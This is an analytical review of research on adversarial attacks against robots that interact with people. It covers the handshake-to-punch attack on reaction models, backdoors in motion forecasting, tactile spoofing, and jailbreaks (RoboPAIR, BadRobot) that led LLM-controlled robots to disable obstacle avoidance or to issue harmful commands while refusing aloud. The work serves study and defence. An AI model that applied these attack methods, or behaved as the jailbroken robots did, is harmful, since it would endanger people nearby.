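# Safety risks of AI agents malfunctioning or behaving aggressively toward people in everyday settings

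## How a robot among people decides what to do, and how it can be misled

Some robots now run on learned models, software that derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) warned in *Adversarial Interaction Attack* that neglecting deliberate attacks on such models might leave machines "malfunctioning or behaving aggressively when they are not supposed to". In their main example, they slightly altered the recorded movement of a person offering a handshake, and a model that computes the partner's response produced a punch.

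The warning contains three claims that each need their own evidence: that such attacks are possible, that they can make a robot aggressive and not just useless, and that they matter in everyday use. Aggressive behaviour here means movement or speech that harms or threatens a person, regardless of intent. Koren and colleagues worked with stick figures on a screen, so their results bear on whether the attacks are possible but not on whether they matter in a shop or living room.

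### One handshake, from camera to motor

The review *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021) divides the gesture into reaching, grasping and shaking. A punch would have to replace the reach, when the robot's arm is already moving toward a person. Before the reach, software has to locate the person and classify the gesture. *RHINO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a control system that does this on a humanoid robot, the Unitree H1. Because the system has separate stages, it is fairly easy to see where an attacker could get in.

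First, a camera in the robot's head records colour and distance, and software reduces the picture to 38 joints of the person's body, the shape of the hands and the object nearest to them. Anyone in view can influence this stage through posture, clothing or a printed pattern, without access to the robot. The stage can also fail by accident, and Chen and colleagues list unfamiliar clothing, unusual sitting postures and body shape among the causes. Altering the picture itself requires more access. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that many robot models are too large for the robot's own computer and run on remote servers. Someone who broke into the connection to the server could edit a warning sign out of the image.

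A neural network then interprets the measurements, estimating thirty times a second what the person wants. The robot starts a handshake only after the estimate has stayed the same for a set number of steps, so one corrupted frame should not trigger one, and an attacker would have to sustain the error. If a robot takes instructions in words, a bystander can also speak to it and might try a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. A sign can carry a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and follow it as an instruction.

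Once the system has selected a handshake, another network takes the recent movements of the person and the robot and outputs the next positions of the robot's arm and hand. This network is a reaction prediction model, which predicts how a partner should move in response to a person's movement. Koren and colleagues attacked a model of this type by altering the joint coordinates in its input. To repeat that on a working robot, an attacker would have to perform the altered movement accurately enough for the camera to register it, which takes unusual bodily control, or break into the system and change the coordinates as they pass from the camera software to the network.

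An attacker can also act long before the robot meets anyone, by supplying training data that plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot model may inherit a backdoor from the language or vision model it is built on, because roboticists often cannot see what data that model was trained on. Data that nobody has tampered with matters too. Koren and colleagues used recordings in which punching, kicking and pushing were three of eight interactions, while the H1 learned friendly motions such as shaking hands, waving and raising a drink. A model trained without examples of punching seems less likely to throw a recognisable punch, though a network that outputs joint positions can still send an arm to the wrong place.

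Controllers then turn the target positions into motor commands. An attacker with access to the robot's network could write those commands directly, regardless of what the camera recorded. *AdvGrasp* (2025), a study of robotic grasping, cites earlier work that found weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, a common software framework. It also cites work in which tampering with sensor data or control signals while a robot and a person worked together led to unsafe behaviour or failed tasks.

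A robot can also be misled through its sense of touch. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) falsified the readings of a robot hand's magnetic touch sensors by attaching a magnetic tag about half a millimetre thick to an object, which could make the hand crush or drop it. The attack worked more than 95% of the time when the grip landed within 8 mm of the intended spot, and the attacker did not have to stay nearby after placing the tag. The targets were objects, but a robot that used such sensors to control its grip on a person's hand would rely on the same kind of readings. It would be harder, however, to attach a tag to a hand than to a box.

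Guardrails and physical limits are the last things that can stop the arm. A guardrail is a separate check that can block a plan or movement before the robot carries it out, and a physical limit is a bound on speed, force or distance enforced outside the learned model. The H1 has a supervisor that halts it when its arm comes too close to a person's hands. But the supervisor locates the hands using the same camera as the planner, and Chen and colleagues report that accumulated sensor error caused intentions to be misread and the supervisor to make wrong decisions. An attacker who corrupted the camera image might therefore mislead the planner and disable the supervisor at the same time. The supervisor also measures distance only to the hands, so an arm moving toward a person's face might not trigger it. A limit built into the motors would not have these weaknesses, and an attacker would need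 access to the hardware or its settings to remove it.

Some newer robots have fewer separate stages. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to turn a depth image and the robot's joint readings directly into movement. Using these models, a Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in 31 of 50 trials across five kinds of contact, including handshakes. The robot's response no longer depends on a list of joints, which an attacker could alter but an engineer could also inspect. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, also merge the stages.

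In either design, an early mistake can grow. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that small perception errors build up through decision and movement, partly because robot software rarely passes on how uncertain each estimate is. The robot then commits to a movement when it could have slowed down or looked again.

### How a small change produces a large error

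An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, training data or instructions that makes the model produce a wrong output. An attacker's change to an input is called a perturbation, and ε is its largest permitted size. A perturbation too small to notice can still have a large effect, and the reason is not obvious.

A very simple model multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives an example in which shifting every input by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%. Seven inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, are enough to reproduce those figures if the sum starts at −2, which gives 12%. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.5 and lowers each one that has a negative weight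 by the same amount. Each change adds 0.5 to the sum, so it rises by 3.5 to 1.5, which gives 82%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly have cancelled out.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows more generally that shifting each of *n* inputs by ε can move their weighted sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The more inputs a model has, the smaller each shift can be for the same effect. With 1,000 inputs and the same average weight size, shifting each by 0.0035 has the same effect as the shift of 0.5 above. A figure with fifteen joints in three dimensions supplies 45 numbers per frame, or 1,350 over thirty frames.

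Deep networks are not sums of this kind, and researchers disagree about how far the explanation applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behaved less like a simple sum in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the explanation. The example still illustrates how small changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

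In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how to change each number in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or attack a substitute model and hope the same attack works on the real one. A manufacturer's employee might know the internals, but a visitor to an exhibition normally would not unless the model is public.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong output counts as success, or targeted, where the model must produce a wrong output the attacker chose. The difference is large for a reaction prediction model because its output is a whole sequence of positions, which can be wrong in countless ways. Most wrong sequences would look like flailing or seem unremarkable. The claim about aggression therefore depends on targeted attacks, unless a harmful movement happens to be close to the correct one.

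### Four causes of the same blow

Koren and colleagues imagine an exhibition visitor who holds out a hand to a robot and gets punched in the face. The punch could have four causes, which call for different remedies.

An attacker may have misled the model by changing an input, an instruction or a training set. The fault then lies in that change, since the motors did what the software commanded. A more robust model or an independent guardrail might have prevented the blow.

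An intruder could also take over the robot's controls and send its arm forward. Even a perfect model would not prevent this, because the intruder's commands never pass through it. The remedy is ordinary computer security. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists default passwords and unencrypted connections among the usual weak points.

The model may also have made a mistake without anyone provoking it. Chen and colleagues' intention planner scored 0.98 and 1.0 out of 1 on held-out recordings from two scenes, but 0.79 and 0.64 on people in the setting where the robot would work. In the exhibition story, the visitor happens to wiggle in the damaging pattern. Koren and colleagues call this an inadvertent attack and consider it extremely unlikely, but it is a model error if an attack has to be deliberate.

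Finally, a part may have failed or an operator may have made a mistake. Chen and colleagues mention that the zero position of the robot's arm can drift and that its electronics age. Maintenance and operator training address such problems, which may not involve the learned model.

Xing and colleagues sort causes by whether they arise outside the robot, inside it, or from a mixture of the two, such as an intruder exploiting a software flaw. They group attacks on models, network intrusions and human mistakes together as outside causes, so the category alone does not show whether the learned model was at fault. A bystander could not tell either, because that requires a record of what the sensors measured and which commands reached the motors.

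### Failing at a task and harming a person

A robot malfunctions when it departs from what its designers meant it to do, whether or not anyone caused this. A robot that freezes with its hand half extended, or drops the cup it was passing to someone, has malfunctioned but has not been aggressive, because it neither harmed nor threatened anybody. Two of the three scenarios in Koren and colleagues' paper are failures of this sort. In one, a robot guard offers an intruder a handshake when it should fight. In the other, a robot ticket inspector stays where it is while a fare-dodger keeps a first-class seat.

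Experiments on real robots have produced both failed tasks and dangerous movements toward people. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts three-dimensional models of objects used to train robots. The robots missed their grasp, dropped things or tipped them over, but nobody was hurt. In *ANNIE* (2025), a robot holding a knife was supposed to cut an apple, but in 4 of 10 trials it turned and approached a person nearby. The experimenters had applied the attack to recorded data and then replayed the resulting movements on the robot, so the trials show where such movements lead but not that someone could steer the robot live.

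Studies can report both kinds of result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the study counts as success. A 90% rate for dropped objects is no evidence of how often a robot would hit someone. Failures that involve no aggression can still cause harm, since a dropped cup of hot tea can scald someone.

Some behaviour is wrong for the situation without being violent. Sinha and colleagues list rude gestures, dismissive body language and offensive remarks, which count here as inappropriate, while a spoken threat would count as aggressive.

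### What each kind of evidence can show

A computer experiment can show that a model is vulnerable to an attack if a changed input turns a handshake into a punch even once. It cannot show that a real robot's camera would register the change, or that the robot's motors and guardrails would allow the punch.

Repeated trials on physical robots measure reliability, but the experimenters choose the room and the task and often give the attacker knowledge that an outsider would lack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares two authors with the 2021 warning, lists 30 adversarial attacks on robot control; 19 assume white-box access to the model's internals, and most ran in simulators. Tests without an attacker provide a baseline, since an attack adds little if the robot misbehaves nearly as often without it.

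Hacks of commercially available robots show whether an outsider can reach the camera, microphone or motors of a machine that people own. They don't necessarily involve the learned model, and a researcher who could have moved a robot's arm may never have tried it near a person.

Only injury reports are direct evidence of how often harm happens. Calculating a rate from them requires a count of robots or hours of use, and the reports also have to identify the cause. Few reported attacks may mean that attacks are rare, or that investigators had no logs to distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault.

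## Computer experiments on recorded human movement

Koren and colleagues published their Adversarial Interaction Attack in January 2021. Other researchers had already altered recordings of a single person to make models misidentify the person's action. Koren and colleagues altered one person's movement to control the movement a model computed for another person. This is harder than changing the name of an action because the model has to produce a long sequence of positions that are roughly right and in the right order. They described their attack as the first to replace a whole output sequence in this way.

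### How the attack works

A skeleton sequence is a recording of movement reduced to the positions of a person's joints. If the recording has *T* frames and software tracks *N* joints, each frame x<sub>t</sub> is a list of 3*N* coordinates, and the whole sequence is X = (x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>). The reaction prediction model *f* receives the frames up to the present one and outputs the partner's pose y<sub>t</sub> for the same moment:

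f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) = y<sub>t</sub>

The model therefore has to start a reaction before the gesture is complete. When a person's arm has risen only a few centimetres, the model must already be generating the start of a handshake, a push or a step back.

The attacker starts from a real recording X and chooses a target reaction Y′, for instance a punch from the same dataset. The attack then searches for an altered recording X′ that solves this problem:

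minimise Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖x′<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>‖<sub>∞</sub>  subject to  Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖f(x′<sub>1</sub>, …, x′<sub>t</sub>) − y′<sub>t</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> < κ

The left-hand expression measures the change to the input by adding up the largest shift of any one coordinate in each frame. The right-hand expression measures how far the model's output is from the target by adding up the straight-line distance between the two poses, across all coordinates, in each frame. The output counts as the target reaction if this total is below the tolerance κ. Some tolerance is necessary because people differ in height and handedness, so the same action, such as a punch, can involve different poses.

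To find X′, Koren and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of a spatial loss and a temporal loss, giving the temporal loss a weight of 0.1. The spatial loss is the distance between the model's output and the target, with an allowance of κ/*T* in each frame. The temporal loss adds up the distances between each altered pose and the poses just before and after it, so it is large when a joint jumps. Without the temporal loss, the altered figure tended to change posture abruptly from one frame to the next. Including it meant that smaller changes in the same direction led up to each large one.

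The program shifts every coordinate of the person's movement slightly in the direction that reduces this sum, repeats this 400 times, and trims any shift that has grown larger than ε. The value of κ determines whether the model's reaction counts as a punch.

### The recordings and the networks

*Two-person Interaction Detection Using Body-Pose Features and Multiple Instance Learning*, by Yun, Honorio and colleagues, presented the recordings in 2012, before the attack was developed. They contain about 300 short interactions between seven people, who formed 21 pairs in one laboratory. The pairs approached each other, parted, pushed, kicked, punched, exchanged objects, hugged and shook hands. A Microsoft Kinect, an inexpensive camera that measures depth as well as colour, filmed them at 15 frames per second, and software represented each person as 15 joints. The tracking often failed. Yun and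 colleagues mention a stuck arm and inaccurate skeletons when two bodies overlapped, as in a hug.

Koren and colleagues separated each recording into the movements of the two people and trained two networks to compute one person's movements from the other's. Because the dataset was small, they used every recording twice, swapping the roles. One network, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), computes each output from a stretch of past frames. The other comes from *DeepGRU* (2018), a paper on gesture recognition, and keeps a running summary of the movement that it updates with every frame. Both designs originally classified actions, so the researchers changed the last layers to output positions.

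Koren and colleagues held out four of the 21 pairs for testing. Only seven people formed all the pairs, so most of those in the test recordings had presumably also appeared in the training recordings with someone else. The researchers do not report how accurately the two networks predicted reactions to unaltered movement, so it is hard to tell whether the networks were reliable before the attack succeeded against them.

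The attack altered only the depth coordinate, a joint's distance from the camera. This made the changes easier to control and to draw. Koren and colleagues argue that this restriction also made the attacker's task harder, and that their results should therefore hold for an attacker who can alter all three coordinates.

### What counted as a punch

To set κ, the researchers ran an informal survey of 82 people, including computer science staff and students. For five of the eight target reactions, each judge looked at six outputs, produced with ε between 0.075 and 0.45, and picked the one with the smallest ε that seemed to show the target reaction. The most popular choice determined κ for that reaction. For the other three reactions, the researchers used the average of the five values. The survey by Koren and colleagues gave these results:

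| Target reaction | Most popular ε | Judges who chose it | Answers listed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punching | 0.075 | 58 | 82 | 52.04 |
| Kicking | 0.15 | 71 | 82 | 93.17 |
| Handshaking | 0.225 | 44 | 78 | 79.52 |
| Departing | 0.225 | 26 | 56 | 71.77 |
| Pushing | 0.375 | 49 | 79 | 22.77 |

The threshold for kicking is four times as lenient as the one for pushing. For departing, fewer than a third of the 82 judges made the choice that set the threshold, and 26 answers are missing without explanation. Perhaps those judges found none of the outputs convincing. The judges also knew which reaction they were supposed to find. None of the six outputs came from an unaltered recording, so a judge who would have seen a punch in the unaltered version had no way to show it.

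The thresholds are loose. In a two-second recording of 30 frames, a κ of 52.04 allows an average distance of 1.7 units per frame. If all of that distance were in depth and spread evenly over the 15 joints, each joint could be 0.45 units from its target, as much as the largest perturbation in the experiment. The output might still look like a punch, because a figure that makes the right movement in the wrong place also scores badly on this measure. The researchers surveyed people for this reason, but the study's attack success rates therefore depend heavily on the survey.

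### How often the attack worked

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack reached a 100% success rate against both networks for almost all of the eight target reactions. An ε of 0.225 to 0.3 was enough to change nearly all of DeepGRU's outputs to the reaction Koren and colleagues had chosen. The TCN required an ε of 0.375 to 0.45.

The researchers then fed the recordings altered to fool one network into the other, to imitate an attacker who has only a substitute model. Recordings made to fool the TCN also fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost all targets, at an ε of 0.375 to 0.45. Recordings made to fool DeepGRU fooled the TCN about 30% of the time on average, regardless of ε. Koren and colleagues suspect that an attack has to disturb several layers of patterns to fool the TCN, and that attacks on DeepGRU do not do this.

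An outsider's chances would therefore depend on picking a suitable substitute. They would probably also be lower than these figures, because both networks had trained on the same recordings, and an attacker would rarely have the data a manufacturer used to train its robot.

### The three cases

In the handshake example, the person's body does not stay straight as the arm extends. The stories of the robot guard that greets an intruder and the ticket inspector who never reaches the fare-dodger are based on the other two examples. Koren and colleagues suggest that a passenger might even get the inspector to walk away.

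The handshake example is the only one in which an attack makes the robot aggressive, and it is also the hardest to carry out by moving in front of the robot. The intruder and the fare-dodger control their own bodies and have a reason to practise the damaging movement, but someone offering a handshake has no reason to practise a movement that gets them punched. They would have to make it by accident, or somebody else would have to alter the coordinates inside the system.

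### How subtle the change was

Koren and colleagues describe the perturbations as small, at 2% to 5%, with reference to the range of the depth values (0 to 7.8125), but an ε of 0.225 to 0.45 is 2.9% to 5.8% of that range. A share of the full range is also a poor guide to what a bystander would notice, because a person's body takes up only a small part of it.

The researchers do not give the size of the perturbations in centimetres, which would be more informative. According to *DeepGRU*, the dataset stores normalised values and supplies equations for converting them to metric coordinates. Assuming that 7.8125 units stand for 10 metres, one unit is 1.28 metres and an ε of 0.225 to 0.45 is 29 to 58 cm. The upper figure is roughly the distance from an adult's shoulder to the wrist. *Kinects and Human Kinetics* (2012) reports that the Kinect measures depth reliably only up to 4 metres. If the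 7.8125 units covered only those 4 metres, the same perturbations would be 12 to 23 cm. An observer might mistake a 12 cm sway for fidgeting, but would not mistake a 58 cm shift in the position of a hand for it.

These numbers are upper limits, and many joints may have moved less. Still, the perturbations that gave the near-total success rates don't seem "subtle", at least on the 10-metre reading. The drawings aren't enough to judge this either. Koren and colleagues drew the figures from the side to show the effect of the temporal loss, because changes in depth are visible from there. They imply that their other drawings use a different view, which could hide much of the change.

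The punch may be an exception, because most judges recognised it at the smallest perturbation in the survey, 0.075 (about 10 cm if the range is 10 metres, or 4 cm if it is 4 metres). The average over all eight targets may therefore make the harmful case look more difficult than it was.

### Why a punch was within easy reach

One reason may be how the networks were trained. Every punching recording shows one person punching another. From it, a network learns to recoil from a punch and, when the roles are swapped, to punch someone who is just standing there. Yun and colleagues note that each clip begins with a standing pose, so the first frames of a handshake and of a punching recording can look much the same. For a network trained this way, a punch is already a plausible response to a person standing in front of it, and a small perturbation could be enough to trigger one.

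A developer would be unlikely to train a greeting robot like this on purpose, but could do it by mistake if they collected recordings of people interacting and did not sort them. Koren and colleagues claim that the attack works for any target sequence, including movements that are not in the dataset, but the eight targets used to calculate their success rates all correspond to interactions in it. Their experiment does not show whether an attack could make a model produce a punch if it had never trained on one.

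The experiment did not use a robot either. The networks output coordinates for a human skeleton, and a robot would have to convert these into movements of its own joints. Ko (2020) describes a dataset that includes this conversion, from recorded behaviour between people to movements of NAO, a small humanoid robot. Conversion could weaken a punch, because a robot's arms have different proportions from a person's and its motors limit its speed. Koren and colleagues do not report how fast the fist would move, which strongly affects the injury it could cause.

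The networks also received their input from files, not a live camera. One Kinect had filmed both people from outside the pair, whereas a robot films its partner from where it stands. A change in depth in the recordings is movement toward or away from the Kinect, which the robot might register as a step to the side. Tracking errors like those in the dataset could spoil a carefully altered movement before it reached the model, but they could also help to hide it.

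### Attacks on forecasts of where a person will move

A robot can hurt someone without planning to hit them. A robot that shares a workspace with people may predict where they will be in the next moments and plan its movements around them. If the prediction is wrong, it may move its arm into a space it had predicted would be empty. *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger for factory workers next to robot arms and presents an attack on such predictions.

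The attack is untargeted. It looks for an altered recording X′ of a person's past movement that solves

maximise error(f(X′), Y) − λ · physical penalty(X, X′)

where Y is what the person really did next and no coordinate may shift by more than ε. The error is the average distance between the predicted and the real joint positions. The penalty grows when the alteration changes the speed of a joint or the length of a bone. Koren and colleagues had no such rule about bones, so their attack could stretch a forearm by moving the wrist and leaving the elbow in place. Duan and colleagues also adapted the size of the perturbation to the scale of each recording, because different motion-capture systems use different units.

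They tested four models on three datasets, with full knowledge of the models. Even the smallest perturbation raised the prediction error by 22% to 295%. An increase of 295% almost quadruples the error, but how much that matters depends on the original error. A forecast that was wrong by 2 cm would then be wrong by about 8 cm, which a sensible safety margin would absorb. One that was wrong by 10 cm would be wrong by about 40 cm, and a robot arm passing close to a worker could hit them. The researchers measured forecast errors and did not simulate collisions, so this collision is hypothetical.

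The altered movements looked almost the same as the originals in still pictures, but the differences were more noticeable when Duan and colleagues animated the movements. Anyone standing near a robot would see it moving, as in the animations.

This attack supports part of the 2021 warning better than the handshake does. It requires no violent recordings or chosen target, so removing punches from the training data would not prevent it. But it is weaker evidence for aggression because the attacker cannot choose where the robot's arm goes.

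BadHMP, a 2024 backdoor attack on the same kind of model, adds a particular movement of one limb to some of the training recordings and pairs it with a false forecast. The trained model then produces that forecast whenever the movement appears. Once the backdoor is in place, a live attacker might find the movement easier to carry out than a perturbation, since a person can rehearse a single arm movement.

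### Attacks that keep the movement natural

Other robots decide what a person is doing, then pick a suitable reaction. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, attacked models that make this decision from a skeleton. They argue that earlier attacks left a visible trembling in the movement, which researchers overlooked because the recordings were already noisy. As sensors improve, people who monitor such a system would spot the trembling more easily.

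Their attack uses a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns what natural movement looks like by being trained to remove noise from recordings. The attack pushes a recording toward a different, randomly chosen action, while the diffusion model keeps it close to movements that people really make. The attack uses the recognition model only to check whether its answer has changed, so an attacker could carry it out without knowing the recognition model's internals, although it may need many queries.

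On a high-quality motion-capture dataset, the attack fooled four recent recognition models every time, while four older attacks had average success rates between 34% and 79%. It averaged 99.8% on a second dataset and 100% on a third. In the high-quality recordings, the altered figures' feet slid along the ground about half as much as with the best of the older attacks, and their bones varied less in length. Chang and colleagues report that participants in a user study found this attack's alterations the hardest to notice.

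The new attack's advantage was smaller where the recordings were worse. On the NTU60 dataset, two simple older attacks produced movements statistically closer to natural ones, scoring 3.6 and 3.7 against 10.5 for the new attack (lower is better). With a noisy sensor, even a crude attack may be hard to distinguish from ordinary tracking errors.

An altered movement can look natural but no longer have the same meaning. If the attack turns a wave into something halfway to a punch, a model that labels it "punch" has not made much of a mistake. Chang and colleagues include a term that keeps the altered movement close to the original, but their measures of foot sliding and bone length can't show whether an onlooker would still call it a wave.

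The danger also depends on what the robot can do when it misreads a person's movement. A robot that picks from a fixed list of reactions is limited to those reactions. The H1 humanoid in Chen and colleagues' experiments had learned friendly gestures, so a misreading might make it reach for the hand of someone who was only waving. That would be awkward, and perhaps painful for a person standing too close, but much less harmful than a punch in the face.

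No one performed the altered movements in front of a real robot in any of these experiments. The 2026 attack comes closest to justifying such a test. Chang and colleagues say that people could physically perform its altered movements. The movements also fooled models that had a defence based on random noise, so a slightly inaccurate performance might still work. But people don't make random errors when they copy a movement. They start late, shorten the difficult parts and add habits of their own, and these errors might still defeat the attack.

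### Defences

Koren and colleagues called for defences but did not test any. They mention earlier work on adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data together with the correct answers. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that give the smallest average error. Adversarial training replaces each error with the worst one that a permitted perturbation δ can cause:

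minimise over θ the average of max<sub>‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε</sub> error(f<sub>θ</sub>(X + δ), Y)

A large ε is a problem for models that react to gestures. A model that gives the same answer to every movement within ε of a handshake cannot respond differently to another gesture within that distance. Yun and colleagues point out that handing over an object and shaking hands both involve extending and withdrawing an arm. A robot that had learned to ignore shifts of 58 cm in any joint would ignore most of what distinguishes gestures. Training against shifts of about 10 cm, which may have been enough for the punch, seems more realistic.

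The recognition models that Chang and colleagues attacked used a different defence, randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and chooses the most common answer. This should stop a perturbation that works only if every coordinate is exact. The defence barely affected the new attack, which succeeded in at least 99% of cases against every model. Smoothing can guarantee a stable answer only within a certain distance of the original input. An attack that aims for natural movement and sets no fixed limit on distance can exceed that distance, which may explain the result. The older attacks did worse against the same models, but all the models in the comparison used smoothing, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to it.

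Duan and colleagues compared their four forecasting models and concluded that prior knowledge and modelling semantic information were key to robustness. A network with information about how a body fits together may be harder to mislead by changing the position of a single joint. But even for the most resistant combination of model and dataset, the smallest perturbation raised the error by 22%.

#### Checking whether a movement is possible

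A robot could also check the input before it reacts. Bones do not change length, so a sudden change in the distance between elbow and wrist suggests a tracking error or an attack. Suppose a 25 cm forearm lies at a right angle to the camera's line of sight, and an attacker shifts the wrist's tracked position 29 cm in depth without moving the elbow's. The forearm now appears to be √(25² + 29²) ≈ 38 cm long, about 50% longer than before. A simple check of bone length would catch that, but it would miss an attack that shifted the whole arm together or made the person appear to lean.

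Such a check might stop a good part of the 2021 attack, but later attackers have planned for it. Duan and colleagues penalise changes in bone length, and the altered skeletons in Chang and colleagues' high-quality recordings varied much less than those from most of the older attacks. Checks for sudden jumps have the same weakness, because the temporal loss already smooths the movement. A strict check would also raise false alarms whenever tracking failed, and it failed often in Yun and colleagues' recordings.

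Checking the robot's own planned movement avoids some of these problems. In the handshake example, people could recognise the output as a punch, so software probably could too. In Yun and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier named the interaction correctly about 80% of the time from three frames of both people's joints, or a fifth of a second of movement. They warn that pushing is easy to confuse with punching, but this would hardly matter if the guardrail blocked both. A guardrail that was wrong one time in five would still let some punches through and block many harmless greetings, so the robot would also need a limit on its arm speed. Neither measure would correct a false forecast that leads an arm into a worker, because the arm's planned movement could look normal.

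#### Reacting cautiously to an alarm

A detector is useful only if the robot responds safely to its alarms. A robot that greets visitors could lower its arm, step back or wait for the person to repeat the gesture. A false alarm would then cause little more than an awkward pause, so the designers could use a sensitive detector. A factory robot arm could slow down and keep farther from the worker until its forecasts became reliable again. These experiments used recordings, so they don't show how well such responses would work with people who hesitate, come closer or try to grab the robot's hand.

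Caution also does little against the fare-dodger, who succeeds if the inspector stops. An attacker could trigger the detector on purpose, which might be easier than fooling the model. A robot with a job like this would need another response to an alarm, such as calling a human colleague.

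## Tests on robots that take instructions in words

A robot that takes instructions in words is easier to attack than one that responds to gestures, because anyone who can speak to it, type to it or put a sign in front of its camera can try to attack it. Researchers have carried out such attacks on real machines as well as on recordings.

### From a sentence to a movement

To let a language model control a robot, the developer gives the model a list of functions in the robot's software, such as walking a certain distance, sitting down, taking a picture or grabbing a named object, with examples of their use. When someone makes a request, the model receives the words and a description of the surroundings, and writes a plan or a short program that calls some of the functions. Conventional control software, rather than the model, drives the motors to carry out each call. The robot's sensors then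 supply an updated description, which the model can use to write the next steps.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) studied the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that was already on sale. Its voice assistant converts speech into text and sends it to a language model, apparently GPT-3.5, along with hidden instructions from the manufacturer that describe 24 movement functions. The robot then runs the code the model returns.

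Developers train language models to refuse requests for harmful text, but this training doesn't transfer well to robot movement. Robey and colleagues point out that bomb-making instructions are harmful in nearly any context, while walking forward is harmful only when someone is in the way. The command to walk forward is the same either way, so a model needs accurate information about the room to distinguish the safe case from the harmful one.

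A plan can also be dangerous even if each step looks harmless. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, give the example of a robot that takes a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and puts it on a closet shelf. Walking to the detector, grabbing it and putting it down are ordinary household actions, but together they leave the residents without an alarm. A check that judged each step separately would miss the danger.

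A robot can refuse a harmful instruction aloud and still start to carry it out. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a language model wrote the robot's spoken reply in one field and its commands in another. When they asked it to attack a person with a knife, GPT-3.5 politely declined in the spoken reply but wrote a command to move the knife to the person. The researchers attribute this partly to safety training that contains far more ordinary language than code.

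### The attacks of 2024

RoboPAIR, which Robey and colleagues developed, is a program that searches automatically for a jailbreak. One language model rewrites a harmful request for up to ten rounds, while others score how harmful the target's response is and whether the resulting code would run on the robot. The researchers tried it on the Go2, on a wheeled robot called the Jackal that took its plans from GPT-4o, and on Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA. Each system faced seven harmful tasks, such as running into a person, with five attempts at each. Robey and colleagues report these numbers of successes out of 35:

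| System | What counted as success | Direct request | Fixed jailbreak template | PAIR, an earlier program for attacking chatbots | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | A written plan for dangerous driving | 5 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | Actions that served the harmful task | 1 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 | The robot physically did what was asked | 3 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

RoboPAIR succeeded every time, but the three rows are different kinds of evidence. In the Dolphins test, the researchers gave the model short video clips and judged the plans it wrote, so no car moved. The Jackal did act, but its language model could not bypass the robot's lower-level controls. In one published example, the harmful output was advice on where to place a bomb, based on an inspection of the room. Only the Go2 test required a physical action every time.

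In the bomb-delivery task, the Go2 robot had to walk one metre and sit down, with no bomb on its back. Its success shows that the stated purpose didn't stop it from carrying out the movements, but causing real harm would also have required a bomb.

The collision task is closer to aggressive behaviour. The Go2 has an obstacle-avoidance system, but Robey and colleagues found that the robot would accept code that switched it off, and would then walk into anything in its path. The system does not physically limit the robot, because the language model can disable it. The manufacturer could remove the switch-off function from those the model can call, which would help however easily someone could jailbreak the model.

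To jailbreak the Go2, the researchers extracted its hidden instructions, ran RoboPAIR on a computer to search for requests that would work, and then read those requests into the manufacturer's phone app. A passer-by without access to the app might have had no way to deliver them. The fixed template needed no search and still succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts. Repeating a refused request without the details that made it harmful worked 34 times. PAIR did badly on the Jackal because it misused the planner's functions, so its low score is not a sign that safety training worked.

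For BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests for a robot, including requests involving physical harm, privacy violations, fraud and sabotage. They gave the requests to five models, both directly and using three kinds of attack. One attack gives the robot a villain's role, another exploits mismatches between what the model says and the commands it issues, and the third describes the harmful act in harmless words. GPT-4-turbo produced harmful commands for 25% of the direct requests and for 65% to 83% under attack. GPT-4o did so for 24% of the direct requests and for 45% to 54% under attack.

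Jailbreaks copied from chatbot forums succeeded less often than direct requests, with average success rates of 1% to 14%. They often got the model to accept the harmful request but also made it stop acting as a robot's planner, so it wrote no usable commands. An attack on a robot therefore has to keep the model producing usable commands, which an attack on a chatbot doesn't. This obstacle was not designed as a safeguard, and an attacker who takes the robot's functions into account can avoid it.

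These percentages describe what the models wrote. Zhang and colleagues then connected GPT-4-turbo to real robot arms with a microphone and a depth camera, and tried 35 requests with each attack. On average, the arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57% of attempts, or about 24 of 35, compared with 8 of 35 for direct requests. The same model averaged 71% without an arm, so most of the harmful commands that worked in text seem to have worked on the arms too. The comparison is rough because the arms were tested on only a sample of the requests.

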